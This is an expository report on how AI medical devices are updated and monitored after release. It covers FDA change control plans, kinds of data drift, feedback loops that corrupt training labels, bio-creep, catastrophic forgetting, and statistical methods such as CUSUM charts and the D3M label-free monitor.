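*Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2026) reports that 43 of 794 AI devices had such plans. According to Eglovitch, 90 percent of the plans reported a list of modifications, 83 percent a modification protocol and 72 percent an impact assessment. The researchers therefore found no list of what the maker may change for about four of the 43 devices.

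FDA's guidance suggests a few types of permitted changes: retraining on new data from the same kind of patients, accepting new inputs or equipment, and tuning performance for a particular group within the population the device already serves. The device has to keep its intended use.

Other researchers have reached different counts. Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found 15 AI devices with plans up to the end of 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives 28 out of 168 for 2024 alone, more than half of them in radiology. These two counts cannot both be complete, and they probably differ because the researchers searched FDA's records in different ways. Even by the highest count, five out of six devices authorised that year had no plan.

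Dabek and colleagues call this a missed opportunity and suspect there are barriers that nobody has identified yet. They may be right, but a maker without a plan can still update its device by applying again, and some makers may have no update in mind. A plan also permits updates without requiring them, so a maker can hold one for years without retraining anything.

European rules create similar incentives. Under the EU's AI Act, a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment, unless the maker defined the change at the initial assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law does not specify how detailed that definition must be. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, the cost of reassessment often leads makers to sell a static model. The reform would add change control plans to the EU's medical device law, but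 these too would cover only changes the maker could anticipate.

### How many systems learn in service

The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes "learned" AI, which finishes training before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation and needs a different kind of assurance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that developers train offline and freeze before approval, and leaves learning in operation for later work. An aircraft maker can still collect flight data and train a new version, but that version needs its own approval.

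Nobody keeps a count of safety-critical systems that learn continuously, so any estimate is rough. *AEGIS* describes marketed AI devices as "generally locked" and says that changing them requires controlled validation even under a plan. This is slightly more accurate than Healthcare Dive's December 2024 description of the AI devices then on the market as locked, because FDA had cleared the adaptive iLet insulin system in May 2023.

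Even if all 43 plans that Dabek and colleagues found allowed continuous learning, they would cover only about one in eighteen of the AI devices authorised in those three years. The real share is probably far lower, since a plan can instead provide for a single manual update, as Fibresolve's did. But one in eighteen is not a strict upper limit, because FDA can also authorise adaptation as part of the original device. It did so with the iLet, which it cleared before granting the first plan in the study. In late 2024 Paulsen was still describing what FDA "would likely consider" in a plan for an adaptive algorithm, such as limits on the range of automatic updates, which suggests that the agency had seen few such plans.

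Military systems are harder to count because much about them is secret, but Pentagon policy does require new testing when machine learning changes how an autonomous weapon operates. On the public evidence, continuous learning in safety-critical systems is rare, and the iLet is the clearest example. Almost all other systems said to learn from the field do so through new releases from their makers. The case for this approach depends on whether those releases are better than the ones they replace.

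## Why performance falls after release

The third premise is that updates remove more errors than drift and regressions add. Suppose a sepsis model makes 10 serious errors a month. Over the next year, changes in the hospital's patients raise that monthly total by 3, and a new release removes 4 errors and introduces 2. The maker can truthfully report the repairs, but the model now makes 11 errors a month.

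### Three kinds of drift

Let x be what the system receives, such as a patient's vital signs or a taxi's camera images, and let y be the correct answer. Drift is a change over time in how likely different values of x and y are, alone or together. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) distinguishes three kinds. The clinical examples in this table are based on that paper's, and the road examples are invented.

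| What changes | What stays the same | In a clinic | On the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(x), the mix of inputs | P(y given x) | Patients become younger, but the same signs still point to the same disease | Electric scooters become common where the system used to meet mostly bicycles |
| P(y), how common each answer is | P(x given y) | An outbreak makes a disease more common, but patients who have it look the same as before | A new tram stop means that more of the people waiting at a kerb step into the road, though they move as such people always did |
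| P(y given x), the right answer for a given input | P(x) | New guidelines give the same patient a different diagnosis | A city bans right turns on red, so the same view of a junction now calls for waiting |

Real cases are harder to classify. *Prediction of antimicrobial resistance from MALDI-TOF mass spectra using machine learning* describes a model that uses a bacterium's chemical fingerprint to predict whether an antibiotic will work. The model's performance fell within 6 to 12 months, possibly because the bacteria had changed. P(x) changed if new strains with new fingerprints had appeared, and P(y given x) changed if bacteria with the old fingerprints had become resistant.

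Sometimes a model's measured performance changes only because record-keeping has changed. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reports that the match between predicted risks and recorded outcomes shifted for sepsis and delirium. The researchers suspected that the shift came from the labels, which were based on discharge diagnosis codes. A new coding policy can change those labels even if the patients are the same.

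A fault that was present from the start is not drift, even if nobody finds it for a year. If a self-driving taxi has never recognised a certain kind of trailer, its error rate on those trailers is the same in the twelfth month as in the first, although the number of known errors has grown. Engineers can often distinguish an old fault from drift by running the system on recordings made before its release. If the system also fails on trailers of that kind in the recordings, the fault was present from the start.

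A model can also be inaccurate at a new site from its first day there, without any drift. Guan and colleagues give the example that a model developed at a hospital where 10 percent of patients have sepsis may underestimate the risk at a hospital where 20 percent do.

### A fall in prevalence

Drift can make a model much less useful without making it worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones. Take a model with 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity (the share of healthy patients it does not flag). At first, 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease. The model flags 80 of them and 90 of the 900 healthy patients, so 80 of its 170 alerts, or 47 percent, are correct.

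Prevalence then falls from 10 percent to 2 percent, so 20 patients in 1,000 now have the disease. The model flags 16 of them, along with 98 of the 980 healthy patients. Only 16 of its 114 alerts, or 14 percent, are correct.

Staff used to get about one false alert for every correct alert, and now they get six. Yet total errors have fallen slightly, from 110 (20 missed patients and 90 false alerts) to 102 (4 missed patients and 98 false alerts). Someone counting errors per patient would report an improvement, while a nurse answering the alerts would probably say the model had got worse.

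To deal with this, the maker can recalibrate the model, adjusting its risk estimates to match how often the disease now occurs. It may not need to retrain the whole model. The hospital can also raise the alarm threshold.

### How much retraining recovers

Some of the best evidence for the third premise comes from studies that replay old hospital records in chronological order. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built a model to predict whether patients arriving at an Australian emergency department would be admitted. They trained it on 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023.

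A copy of the model that was never updated was right 83 percent of the time, and copies retrained every three or six months were right about 86 percent of the time. Retraining therefore removed roughly a sixth of the errors. Nearly all of the gain came from fewer false predictions of admission. With or without retraining, the model correctly predicted about 65 percent of real admissions.

Retraining also reduced the average error in the predicted number of beds from 7.4 a day to between 4.0 and 4.5. Even with retraining, that error grew over the six years. Each retraining used all the data back to 2016, so a large recent change could have little weight.

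*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* reports a similar test for children. It measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen admitted patient higher than a randomly chosen patient who was not admitted. Without updates, AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024. With weekly retraining, it fell only to 0.838, and the error in predicted beds shrank.

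Both studies support the premise, but only for models whose predictions do not affect care. The researchers used old records, so no doctor had acted on a prediction and the predictions had not affected the labels. Hospitals, however, use sepsis models to change what happens to patients.

### When a model changes its own labels

In a feedback loop, a system's outputs change the outcomes that people later use to score or retrain it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) contrasts self-fulfilling predictions with self-negating ones. If a model predicts that a patient will die and doctors therefore withhold treatment, the patient may die because of the prediction. A prediction that a patient will return to hospital looks wrong if it leads staff to arrange a follow-up visit that prevents the return.

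Driving also has feedback loops. If a self-driving taxi slows down because it predicts that another car will cut in, it makes room for that car to do so. But the taxi's actions don't affect some of its labels, such as whether a road user is a cyclist.

In the earlier example of 1,000 patients at 10 percent prevalence, the model raised 170 alerts, of which 80 were correct. If treatment prevents half of those 80 outcomes, the model is as good as before, but its measured performance falls. The hospital's records now show 40 correct alerts out of 170, or 24 percent instead of 47 percent. Apparent sensitivity also falls, from 80 percent to 67 percent, because the records contain only 60 cases and the model flagged 40 of them.

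If the maker retrains on these records, 40 patients whom treatment saved will enter the training data as false alarms. The new version will learn to give similar patients lower scores, and some of them may then go untreated.

The result of repeated retraining depends on how strongly the predictions affect outcomes. Suppose a group of patients has a 50 percent risk without treatment, and each percentage point of predicted risk leads staff to provide enough treatment to lower the actual risk by half a point. If the model predicts 50 percent, 25 percent of the patients fall ill. After retraining, it predicts 25 percent, staff provide less treatment, and 37.5 percent fall ill. With further retraining, the predictions move to 37.5, 31 and 34 percent and settle at about 33. If each predicted point lowered the actual risk by a full point, the predictions would keep alternating between 50 percent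 and zero.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites general results showing that, under certain mathematical conditions, repeated retraining converges when the model's influence is small. The model may still be misleading after it converges. For example, a predicted risk of 33 percent is correct for patients who get the care that such a prediction prompts, but it understates the risk for untreated patients.

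Self-fulfilling predictions can be more dangerous, because the model may look accurate while it does harm. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients with the longest expected survival. Its model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But those tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped. They die even sooner, and the model still distinguishes patients with shorter and longer survival as well as before. Retraining on the new records would reinforce the mistake.

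### Simulations of feedback loops

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated a self-fulfilling loop using records of 31,269 intensive-care stays in Boston, about 10 percent of which ended in death. They changed a patient's label from survival to death whenever the model wrongly predicted death and the simulated doctor trusted the prediction. They then updated the model year by year.

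Updating the model worked much better than keeping the one trained on data from 1996 and 1997 when there was no feedback loop, but the old model outperformed the updated one when there was. The model initially predicted death for 20 percent of survivors. That share kept rising when doctors always trusted the model, and rose more slowly when they sometimes relied on their own judgment.

Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis. Among 1,000 such patients, 900 would survive with proper treatment, and the model would predict death for 180 of those 900. If all 180 then died, deaths would rise from 100 to 280. The hospital would surely notice that increase, so a weaker form of the loop is more plausible.

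*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) reports simulations based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. The simulations varied how often staff followed a model's predictions and how well the resulting treatment worked. With sensitivity held at 90 percent, a model that predicted deaths lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity after one retraining.

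One model could also reduce another's performance. A mortality model built after a kidney-injury model was in use lost 8 to 15 percent of its specificity. When the two ran together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 percent. A hospital would struggle to predict its own losses within these ranges, since it rarely knows in advance how closely staff will follow a model or how much that will help.

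Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated a loop in which a model's alerts lead to treatment that prevents the predicted outcome. The model never changed, but when its alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, its measured sensitivity was about 40 percent too low and the measured share of correct alerts was about 65 percent too low. A hospital that trusted those figures might retrain or abandon a model that was saving lives.

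These studies show that retraining can do harm, but as simulations they cannot show how often it does so in working hospitals.

### Repairing the labels

One remedy is to leave suspect cases out of the training data. In Adam and colleagues' simulation, the best method was to discard every new case the model had flagged. This worked almost as well as removing exactly the labels the researchers knew to be false. However, a model updated this way learns nothing new about the patients it flags, for whom accuracy matters most.

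*MLHOps* (2023) recommends choosing a suitable alarm threshold to limit the growth of errors. That may help, but when Adam and colleagues reset the threshold after every update, false alarms still increased because some of the labels they used to set it were already wrong.

A hospital could instead withhold the model's output for a random sample of patients and record their outcomes. This gives clean labels, but Ansari and colleagues point out that it becomes hard to justify once staff rely on the alerts, since patients without alerts may get worse care.

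Their own proposal is to estimate how many bad outcomes the model prevented and correct the performance figures accordingly. For the share of alerts that are right, the formula is:

corrected share = observed share − (model's effect on the outcome rate ÷ alert rate)

In the worked example, the observed share is 40 out of 170, or 0.235. The model prevented 40 outcomes among 1,000 patients, so its effect is −0.04, and the alert rate is 0.17. The corrected share is 0.235 + 0.04/0.17 = 0.47, which matches the true share.

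The answer is accurate only if the estimate of the treatment's effect is accurate. If the hospital believed that treatment had prevented 60 outcomes instead of 40, it would get 59 percent. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate assumes no unmeasured differences between treated and untreated patients, an assumption nobody can test. The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes, with one prediction per patient.

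Even correcting the totals perfectly would not repair the training data. Of the 170 patients with alerts, 130 stayed well. Treatment prevented illness in 40 of them and the other 90 would have stayed well without it, but nobody can tell from the totals which patients were in which group. Vaid and colleagues suggest that hospitals may have to record when a model was used. With those records, the maker would at least know which labels might be wrong.

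### Bio-creep

A series of updates can make a system worse even if the labels are right and every update passes its test. This happens when the test allows each version to be slightly worse than the one before, and the small losses add up. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) call this *bio-creep*, a term from drug trials, in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*.

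In one simulation, a maker proposed 200 updates to a diagnostic model, one after another. Each was 2.5 percentage points worse than the current version on either sensitivity or specificity and 1.25 points better on the other. To be approved, an update had to be better than the version then in use on one measure and no more than 5 points worse on the other.

The rule approved about nine updates. Sensitivity fell from 78.8 to 71.5 percent and specificity from 78.7 to 71.9 percent. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of them sick, these drops would mean about 7 more missed cases and 61 more false alarms.

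Feng and colleagues designed these proposals to cause creep, whereas real makers presumably try to improve their products. In another simulation, the proposals improved for a while and then alternately worsened and improved. Under the same rule, sensitivity rose from about 70 to 80 percent.

Comparing every proposal with the original version did worse in that second simulation, ending at 75 percent. FDA's intensive-care alarm example uses this comparison, which stops a device from falling far below its original performance but allows a maker to lose most of what earlier updates gained.

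Feng and colleagues propose testing each update against all the versions approved so far, while limiting the expected number of bad approvals. This prevented the creep in the first simulation but delayed good updates in a third, in which the maker retrained a model on a growing set of data. The model's sensitivity ended at about 95 percent under both the strict rule and a policy of approving everything. Because of the delay, however, its average sensitivity over the whole period was 82.5 percent under the strict rule, compared with 92.2 percent under the permissive one.

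The strict rule also worked badly when the ranking of the versions kept changing, because an inferior update could look superior when tested. Its protection may therefore fail under heavy drift, when a maker has the most reason to update. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could carry out a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

### Forgetting

Retraining can also make a model worse at something it used to do well. The model uses the same parameters for many kinds of cases, so adjusting them to fit new cases can undo what it learned from older ones. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. For example, a hospital model retrained on data from a winter with many flu cases might get worse at recognising a rare infection that no patient had that winter.

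Guan and colleagues warn that forgetting may affect rare conditions and particular groups of patients. If a condition accounts for 1 percent of cases and the model's accuracy on it falls from 90 to 50 percent, overall accuracy drops by only 0.4 percentage points. A small improvement on common cases would hide the loss.

Developers can preserve a model's old behaviour during retraining by mixing old cases into the new training data, penalising large changes to the parameters, or freezing part of the model. This is a problem if the right answer has changed. For example, a self-driving taxi retrained on recordings from before a ban on right turns on red would learn to make turns that are now illegal.

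The choice of data for refitting involves a similar conflict, because recent data helps a model adapt to change but is also the data the model has had the most chance to distort. Adam and colleagues cite earlier research that found it best to refit models on only the past year's data, because models refitted this way adapted fastest when the hospital changed its records system. In their own simulation, however, this was one of the worst methods, and refitting on all the data limited false alarms better.

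### Updates that break what users trusted

Forgetting is one cause of regressions, and average accuracy can hide regressions of any cause. Suppose an update raises a model's accuracy from 95 to 98 percent, so that errors among 1,000 cases fall from 50 to 20. The old version may have also failed on all 20 of those cases, or on none of them.

An update can make a model more accurate overall but add errors in cases where people have learned to accept its advice. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who has learned over a year that a model is reliable for elderly patients. The updated model is more accurate overall but makes new errors on elderly patients, and the doctor continues to trust it for them.

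Researchers tested the idea with online workers playing a game. An AI called Marvin advised each worker whether an object was defective. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents. A worker could also have the answer computed, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80 percent of the time, so accepting everything earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong.

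Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 percent for some of the workers. Teams did better when the update introduced no new errors. When it did, they did worse than teams whose Marvin had not been updated, because workers had to relearn its weaknesses. The task was a game with coloured shapes, which is very different from hospital work. Workers could adapt quickly because they saw the result of every decision, while a doctor may wait months to learn that advice was wrong.

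Bansal and colleagues also measured how often updates introduce new errors. They trained one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, then calculated the share of the first model's correct answers that the second also got right. The share was only 40 percent for one type of model predicting hospital deaths, although the second model was clearly better overall. It ranged from 53 to 76 percent across the other models and tasks. Successive releases of a mature product usually differ less than these pairs, so the figures probably overstate the problem for such products.

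One remedy is to penalize the new model during training for errors on cases that the old version got right. A small penalty preserved more of the old version's correct answers with little loss of accuracy, but a large one made the new model less accurate. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (2023) applies the idea to models that rank patients by risk.

Regressions in a driverless taxi can hurt people even though there is no supervising driver to mislead. Waymo's school-bus fault was one such regression. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, advises developers to find the cause of a decline before choosing a remedy, and to repeat every pre-release test after changing a model. Repeating the tests will catch a regression only if one of them covers the situation where it occurs. Otherwise the developer has to find it in field data.

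## How a fall in performance is detected

Error counts vary by chance, so one bad week is weak evidence that a system has got worse. A hospital model with a long-run error rate of 5 percent will make eight or more errors in about one of every eight batches of 100 cases. Staff would soon ignore an alarm that went off for each of those batches, but requiring near certainty before raising an alarm could let a real decline go on for months. Monitoring is therefore a statistical test repeated for as long as the system is in use, and its design has to balance fast detection against false alarms.

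### Control charts for labeled cases

The simplest method is to count errors each month and compare the count with a limit. This method is slow because nobody interprets the results until the month ends (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024, *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*). A running total of actual errors minus expected errors changes with every case, but a period with fewer errors than expected can push the total so low that it hides a later rise in errors.

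The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero. After each labeled case, the monitoring software calculates

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + W_t)

where S_t is the score after case t and W_t is that case's log-likelihood ratio. To get W_t, divide the probability of the result if performance has fallen by its probability if performance is normal, and take the natural logarithm. The alarm goes off when S_t reaches a chosen threshold.

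Suppose the normal error rate is 5 percent and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 10 percent. Each error adds ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.693 to the score and each correct case adds ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.054, so about 13 correct cases cancel one error. At the normal rate, there is one error in every 20 cases on average, so the score keeps returning to zero. At the higher rate, it rises by an average of 0.0207 per case (0.1 × 0.693 − 0.9 × 0.054).

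With a threshold of 4, dividing 4 by 0.0207 suggests an alarm after about 190 labeled cases. The true average is nearer 160, because the score cannot go below zero and so never has to recover from a negative value. While performance is normal, the same chart gives a false alarm about once in 4,000 cases. Raising the threshold to 5 makes false alarms nearly three times rarer, but detection takes about 210 cases. Smaller declines take much longer to detect. If the error rate rises only to 7 percent, the chart with a threshold of 4 needs more than 500 cases on average.

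These figures treat all cases as equally difficult. Cordier and colleagues designed their chart for surgeons and adjusted it for each patient's risk. The same adjustment would suit an AI system. On a chart tuned to detect a doubling of the odds of an error, a mistake on a case with a 5 percent expected error rate adds 0.64 to the score, while a mistake on one with a 50 percent rate adds 0.29. Without this adjustment, a month of difficult patients could look like a decline in the model's performance.

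The hospital also has to choose which measure of performance to chart. Guan and colleagues describe research on kidney-injury models that kept ranking patients by risk about equally well for nine years while their predicted probabilities drifted away from the actual rates. A chart of ranking performance would not have shown this drift. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) applies CUSUM to the match between predicted probabilities and outcomes, and recommends control limits that adjust over time to keep the false-alarm rate constant.

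### Late, missing and substitute labels

A CUSUM chart can only use labeled cases, so the average time to an alarm is roughly the delay before a label arrives, plus the number of labeled cases the chart needs divided by the number staff label each day.

If a hospital scores 20 patients a day and every label arrives immediately, the chart in the example detects the doubled error rate after about eight days. By then the model has scored 160 patients and made about eight more errors than it normally would. If labels take 30 days and staff have time to label only two patients a day, detection takes about 110 days, and the model will have scored 2,200 patients and made about 110 extra errors. For Fibresolve, the lung-disease software whose patients waited a median of 213 days for a final diagnosis, a chart of final diagnoses would start to accumulate evidence of a fall about seven months after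 it began.

In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) simulated how delays in receiving labels affect detection. They built the simulator from a survey of mental health among technology workers and used a model to predict who would seek treatment. Over 20 steps of about 1.7 days each, they gradually weakened the link between symptoms interfering with a person's work and that person seeking treatment. A check for a 5-point fall in precision, the share of positive predictions that are right, first went off at step 6 with immediate labels and at step 10 with a one-week delay. With a one-month delay, it never went off during the simulation.

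Missing labels distort a chart of a model's performance if they are not missing at random. If a hospital reviews only the model's alarms, the chart will leave out the patients the model missed. Labeling a small random sample of all patients deals with this, though it will be slow to reveal a fall in performance. Feedback loops are a separate problem, and can make a useful model look worse than it is.

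Some hospitals could use substitute labels instead of waiting for a final diagnosis. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system in which a large language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports and software compares them with the imaging AI's predictions. This is much faster, but the language model makes errors too. If its error rate changes after an update, the imaging model's measured performance may fall even though the imaging model has not changed.

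### Monitoring without labels

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 papers and other publications. It notes that labels are often unavailable while a system is in use, so developers treat changes in the inputs or predictions as a proxy for performance.

The most direct method is to compare recent inputs with older ones. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, such as those for the ages of this month's patients and last year's. Other tests compare many inputs together. All of these tests can raise an alarm over a harmless change, such as a rise in the number of young patients, whom the model diagnoses well. Testing inputs one at a time creates further false alarms. With 22 independent inputs and a 5 percent false-alarm rate for each, every round of testing has a 68 percent chance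 of at least one false alarm.

A hospital can monitor a model's outputs with cumulative sum (CUSUM) charts. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* reports a feasibility study that used them to check whether chest X-ray software had begun to report a finding too often or too rarely. CUSUM suits this task because, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* explains, it detects small, gradual changes better than methods that compare one time window with another. But the FAMOS charts adjusted only for patients' age and sex, so a real winter rise in pneumonia could look like a software fault.

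Another approach estimates accuracy from the model's own confidence. If a model assigns an average probability of 92 percent to its answers, it should be right about 92 percent of the time. Neural networks are usually overconfident, so developers first adjust the probabilities using labeled cases. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses a confidence cutoff instead of the average. If a model is right on 90 percent of labeled cases, the cutoff is the confidence level that 90 percent of those cases exceed. If only 80 percent of new cases exceed it, the method estimates that accuracy has fallen to 80 percent. In the paper's tests, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods.

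Overall accuracy can look fine while a model misses most cases of a rare disease. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) found that adjusting a model's confidence in the same way for all diagnoses works badly when some are much rarer than others, because models tend to be overconfident about common answers and underconfident about rare ones. Their tool, MOVAL, adjusts confidence separately for each diagnosis and can also estimate sensitivity, the share of actual cases that the model detects. Across 6,572 test settings, it reduced estimation error by 43 percent in real-world classification tasks. They mainly studied changes in image acquisition, such as different scanner settings, which often leave the right diagnosis unchanged.

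### An algorithm that uses disagreement

Several models can fit the same training data about equally well and still give different answers on new cases. When they disagree on a case, the training data did not determine the answer, so the model in use is more likely to be wrong. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a three-stage monitoring algorithm called D3M.

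1. *Train.* The last layer of the neural network learns a probability distribution over its outputs. The average of this distribution gives the model's prediction, and random samples from it give plausible alternative predictions.
2. *Calibrate.* The algorithm takes a batch of cases like those in the training data and generates many alternative sets of predictions. For each set, it calculates the share of cases on which the alternative differs from the model, and it records the largest share. Repeating this with many batches shows how much disagreement is normal.
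3. *Deploy.* The algorithm does the same calculation on a batch of new, unlabeled cases. It raises an alarm if the disagreement is above a high percentile of the normal range.

If the largest disagreement was below 12 percent in nine out of ten calibration batches, a new batch with 15 percent disagreement would set off an alarm set to a 10 percent false-alarm rate. The hospital can run the test without labels or the original training data.

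Nguyen and colleagues prove that, for an idealised version that chooses between two answers, the false-alarm rate is at most α + (1 − α) × O(exp(−nε₀² + d)) when the inputs change without harming performance. α is the chosen false-alarm rate, n is the number of training cases, ε₀ is a safety margin for error and d measures how complex the models are. The extra term is tiny when the models are simple and there is plenty of training data, but d can exceed nε₀² for a very large neural network, in which case the bound provides no guarantee.

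They also prove that the algorithm will probably detect a harmful change if it has enough new cases and the largest possible disagreement between the original model and the alternatives is greater on the new data than on the old. If the original model is poor, the alternatives may already disagree with it as much on the old data. The detection rate then falls to about the false-alarm rate, however many cases the hospital collects.

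The researchers tested D3M at a false-alarm rate of 10 percent on data where they knew performance had fallen. The table compares D3M with Detectron, an earlier method that also uses disagreement.

| Data | Cases per batch | Detected by D3M | Detected by Detectron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from different hospitals | 10 | 38% | 24% |
| | 20 | 25% | 57% |
| | 50 | 69% | 82% |
| Everyday photographs from a newer collection | 10 | 40% | 37% |
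| | 20 | 45% | 54% |
| | 50 | 74% | 83% |
| Lymph-node slides from different hospitals | 10 | 89% | 97% |
| | 20 | 93% | 100% |
| | 50 | 99% | 96% |

D3M is easier to run than Detectron, which needs the training data and has to train further models during monitoring. But D3M is less reliable. On the heart records, its detection rate with 50 cases had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs, so a hospital that set it up once could easily get a monitor much worse than average.

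Nguyen and colleagues also used hospital records to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little performance in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. The researchers then trained a model only on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on mixtures that included other ages. Performance fell clearly in the more extreme mixtures, and both D3M and the rival methods detected the change. The evidence that D3M detects harmful change in hospital records therefore comes from a large shift that the researchers created themselves.

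### What unlabeled data cannot reveal

The proofs for D3M assume that the right answer for a given input stays the same. If a city bans right turns on red, every such turn a self-driving taxi makes becomes an error. But its cameras will record the same junctions as before, its software will be just as confident, and alternative versions trained on the same old recordings will agree with it, so none of the three label-free methods can detect the problem.

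Lafrance and colleagues simulated a change in P(y given x) without changing the inputs. Precision fell from 78 percent to below 70 percent, and none of the three types of input test gave a reliable alarm. One test exceeded its limit at 14 of the 21 measurements, but some of those came before precision had fallen, and the researchers attribute them to chance.

Garg and colleagues proved that this limit applies to every method. Without labels, nobody can work out a model's accuracy on new data unless they assume enough about the change to determine P(y given x). An invented example shows that even knowing that one of two common kinds of drift has occurred is not enough.

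Unlabeled data cannot always show whether a model is making more errors. Suppose a model flags every patient who has a certain sign. Of 1,000 patients, 200 are sick. The sign appears in 160 of them and in 160 of the 800 healthy patients, so the model makes 200 errors (40 missed patients and 160 false alarms). Later, 440 of every 1,000 patients have the sign, and two different changes could produce these same unlabeled data. If the disease has become more common but the sign is still as frequent among sick patients and among healthy ones, 400 patients are now sick and the model still makes 200 errors. If the mix of patients has changed but those with the sign are as likely to be sick as before, and so are those without it, the model makes about 253 errors.

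Each label-free method can also fail in its own way. Input tests cannot tell harmful changes from harmless ones. Confidence estimates go wrong when a model assigns high confidence to its answers on unfamiliar cases, and disagreement fails when all the alternatives share a mistake. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) warns that the error in its own label-free estimate may grow steadily with time. It proposes asking for labels when the estimate becomes too uncertain, starting with the cases that contribute most to the uncertainty. This is a sensible use of a doctor's time, but a hospital should not treat the error rate on these cases as the model's overall error rate, because they were selected for being difficult.

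### Separate tests for changed data and lost performance

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals should test separately for changes in the data and for loss of performance. A model can perform well on new kinds of patients, so a change in the data is not evidence of harm. Each test should have a known false-alarm rate and a known chance of detecting a change, which informal checks by clinicians do not have.

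One proposal is for hospitals to test first for a change in the data. If the data has changed, the hospital tests the model's performance, then looks for the patients most affected and collects labels from them. The performance test can check whether performance has dropped by more than an agreed amount since release or has fallen below a fixed minimum. The fixed minimum matters because a model that was barely acceptable at release has little room to get worse.

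Testing in this order requires fewer labels, but if the hospital tests only the inputs in the first stage, a change in P(y given x) alone would never trigger the performance test. Dolin and colleagues include a test for such changes, though it needs labels. A hospital would do better to check a small random sample of labeled cases on a regular schedule, whatever the input tests find.

A model can also pass the performance test after its accuracy has fallen too far, because the test assumes that performance is acceptable until the data show otherwise. Suppose a model was right 90 percent of the time at release, the hospital will tolerate a loss of 3 points, and the model's true accuracy is now 84 percent. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the test will catch the fall only about one time in five if it uses 100 labeled cases, and more than four times in five if it uses 1,000. In FDA's example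 for testing an update, by contrast, the new version fails unless the data rule out an unacceptable loss. A hospital needs a test of that kind if it wants evidence that its model still works.

Dolin and colleagues considered letting the model learn continuously instead. They object that this usually needs frequent labels too, and a constantly changing model is hard to audit. A model that learns from each new batch can also fit random noise and become less accurate without anyone noticing. It therefore needs an external test at least as much as a locked model does.

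### Subgroups and repeated looks

Average performance can hide a serious decline in a small group of patients, but a separate chart for each group is slow to detect it. If a group makes up 5 percent of patients, collecting the 160 labeled cases in the CUSUM example requires scoring about 3,200 patients. More charts also bring more false alarms. If a hospital has charts by age, sex, ward and diagnosis, each patient appears on four of them, and false alarms come about four times as often.

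In simulations covering 16 diseases, *KAISEN* (2026), an auditing tool for patient subgroups, shows how the choice of threshold affects the trade-off between detecting changes quickly and avoiding false alarms. With the lowest threshold, CUSUM detected the change in 41 of 48 runs but gave 59 false alarms. Doubling the threshold reduced the false alarms to 11, but it also reduced the detections to 38 and raised the median delay from zero to two batches of data.

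Dolin and colleagues suggest testing whether the pattern of a model's right and wrong answers across patients has changed. The test could detect that a model had improved for young patients and worsened for old ones, even if its average accuracy was the same. However, it compares patients' characteristics and the model's correctness together, so it could also detect a change when the patients have changed but the model is as accurate as before for each type of patient.

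Testing the data repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm, much as adding charts does. A weekly test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate has a 93 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. D3M at its 10 percent setting would give about five false alarms a year if a hospital ran it every week on unchanged data.

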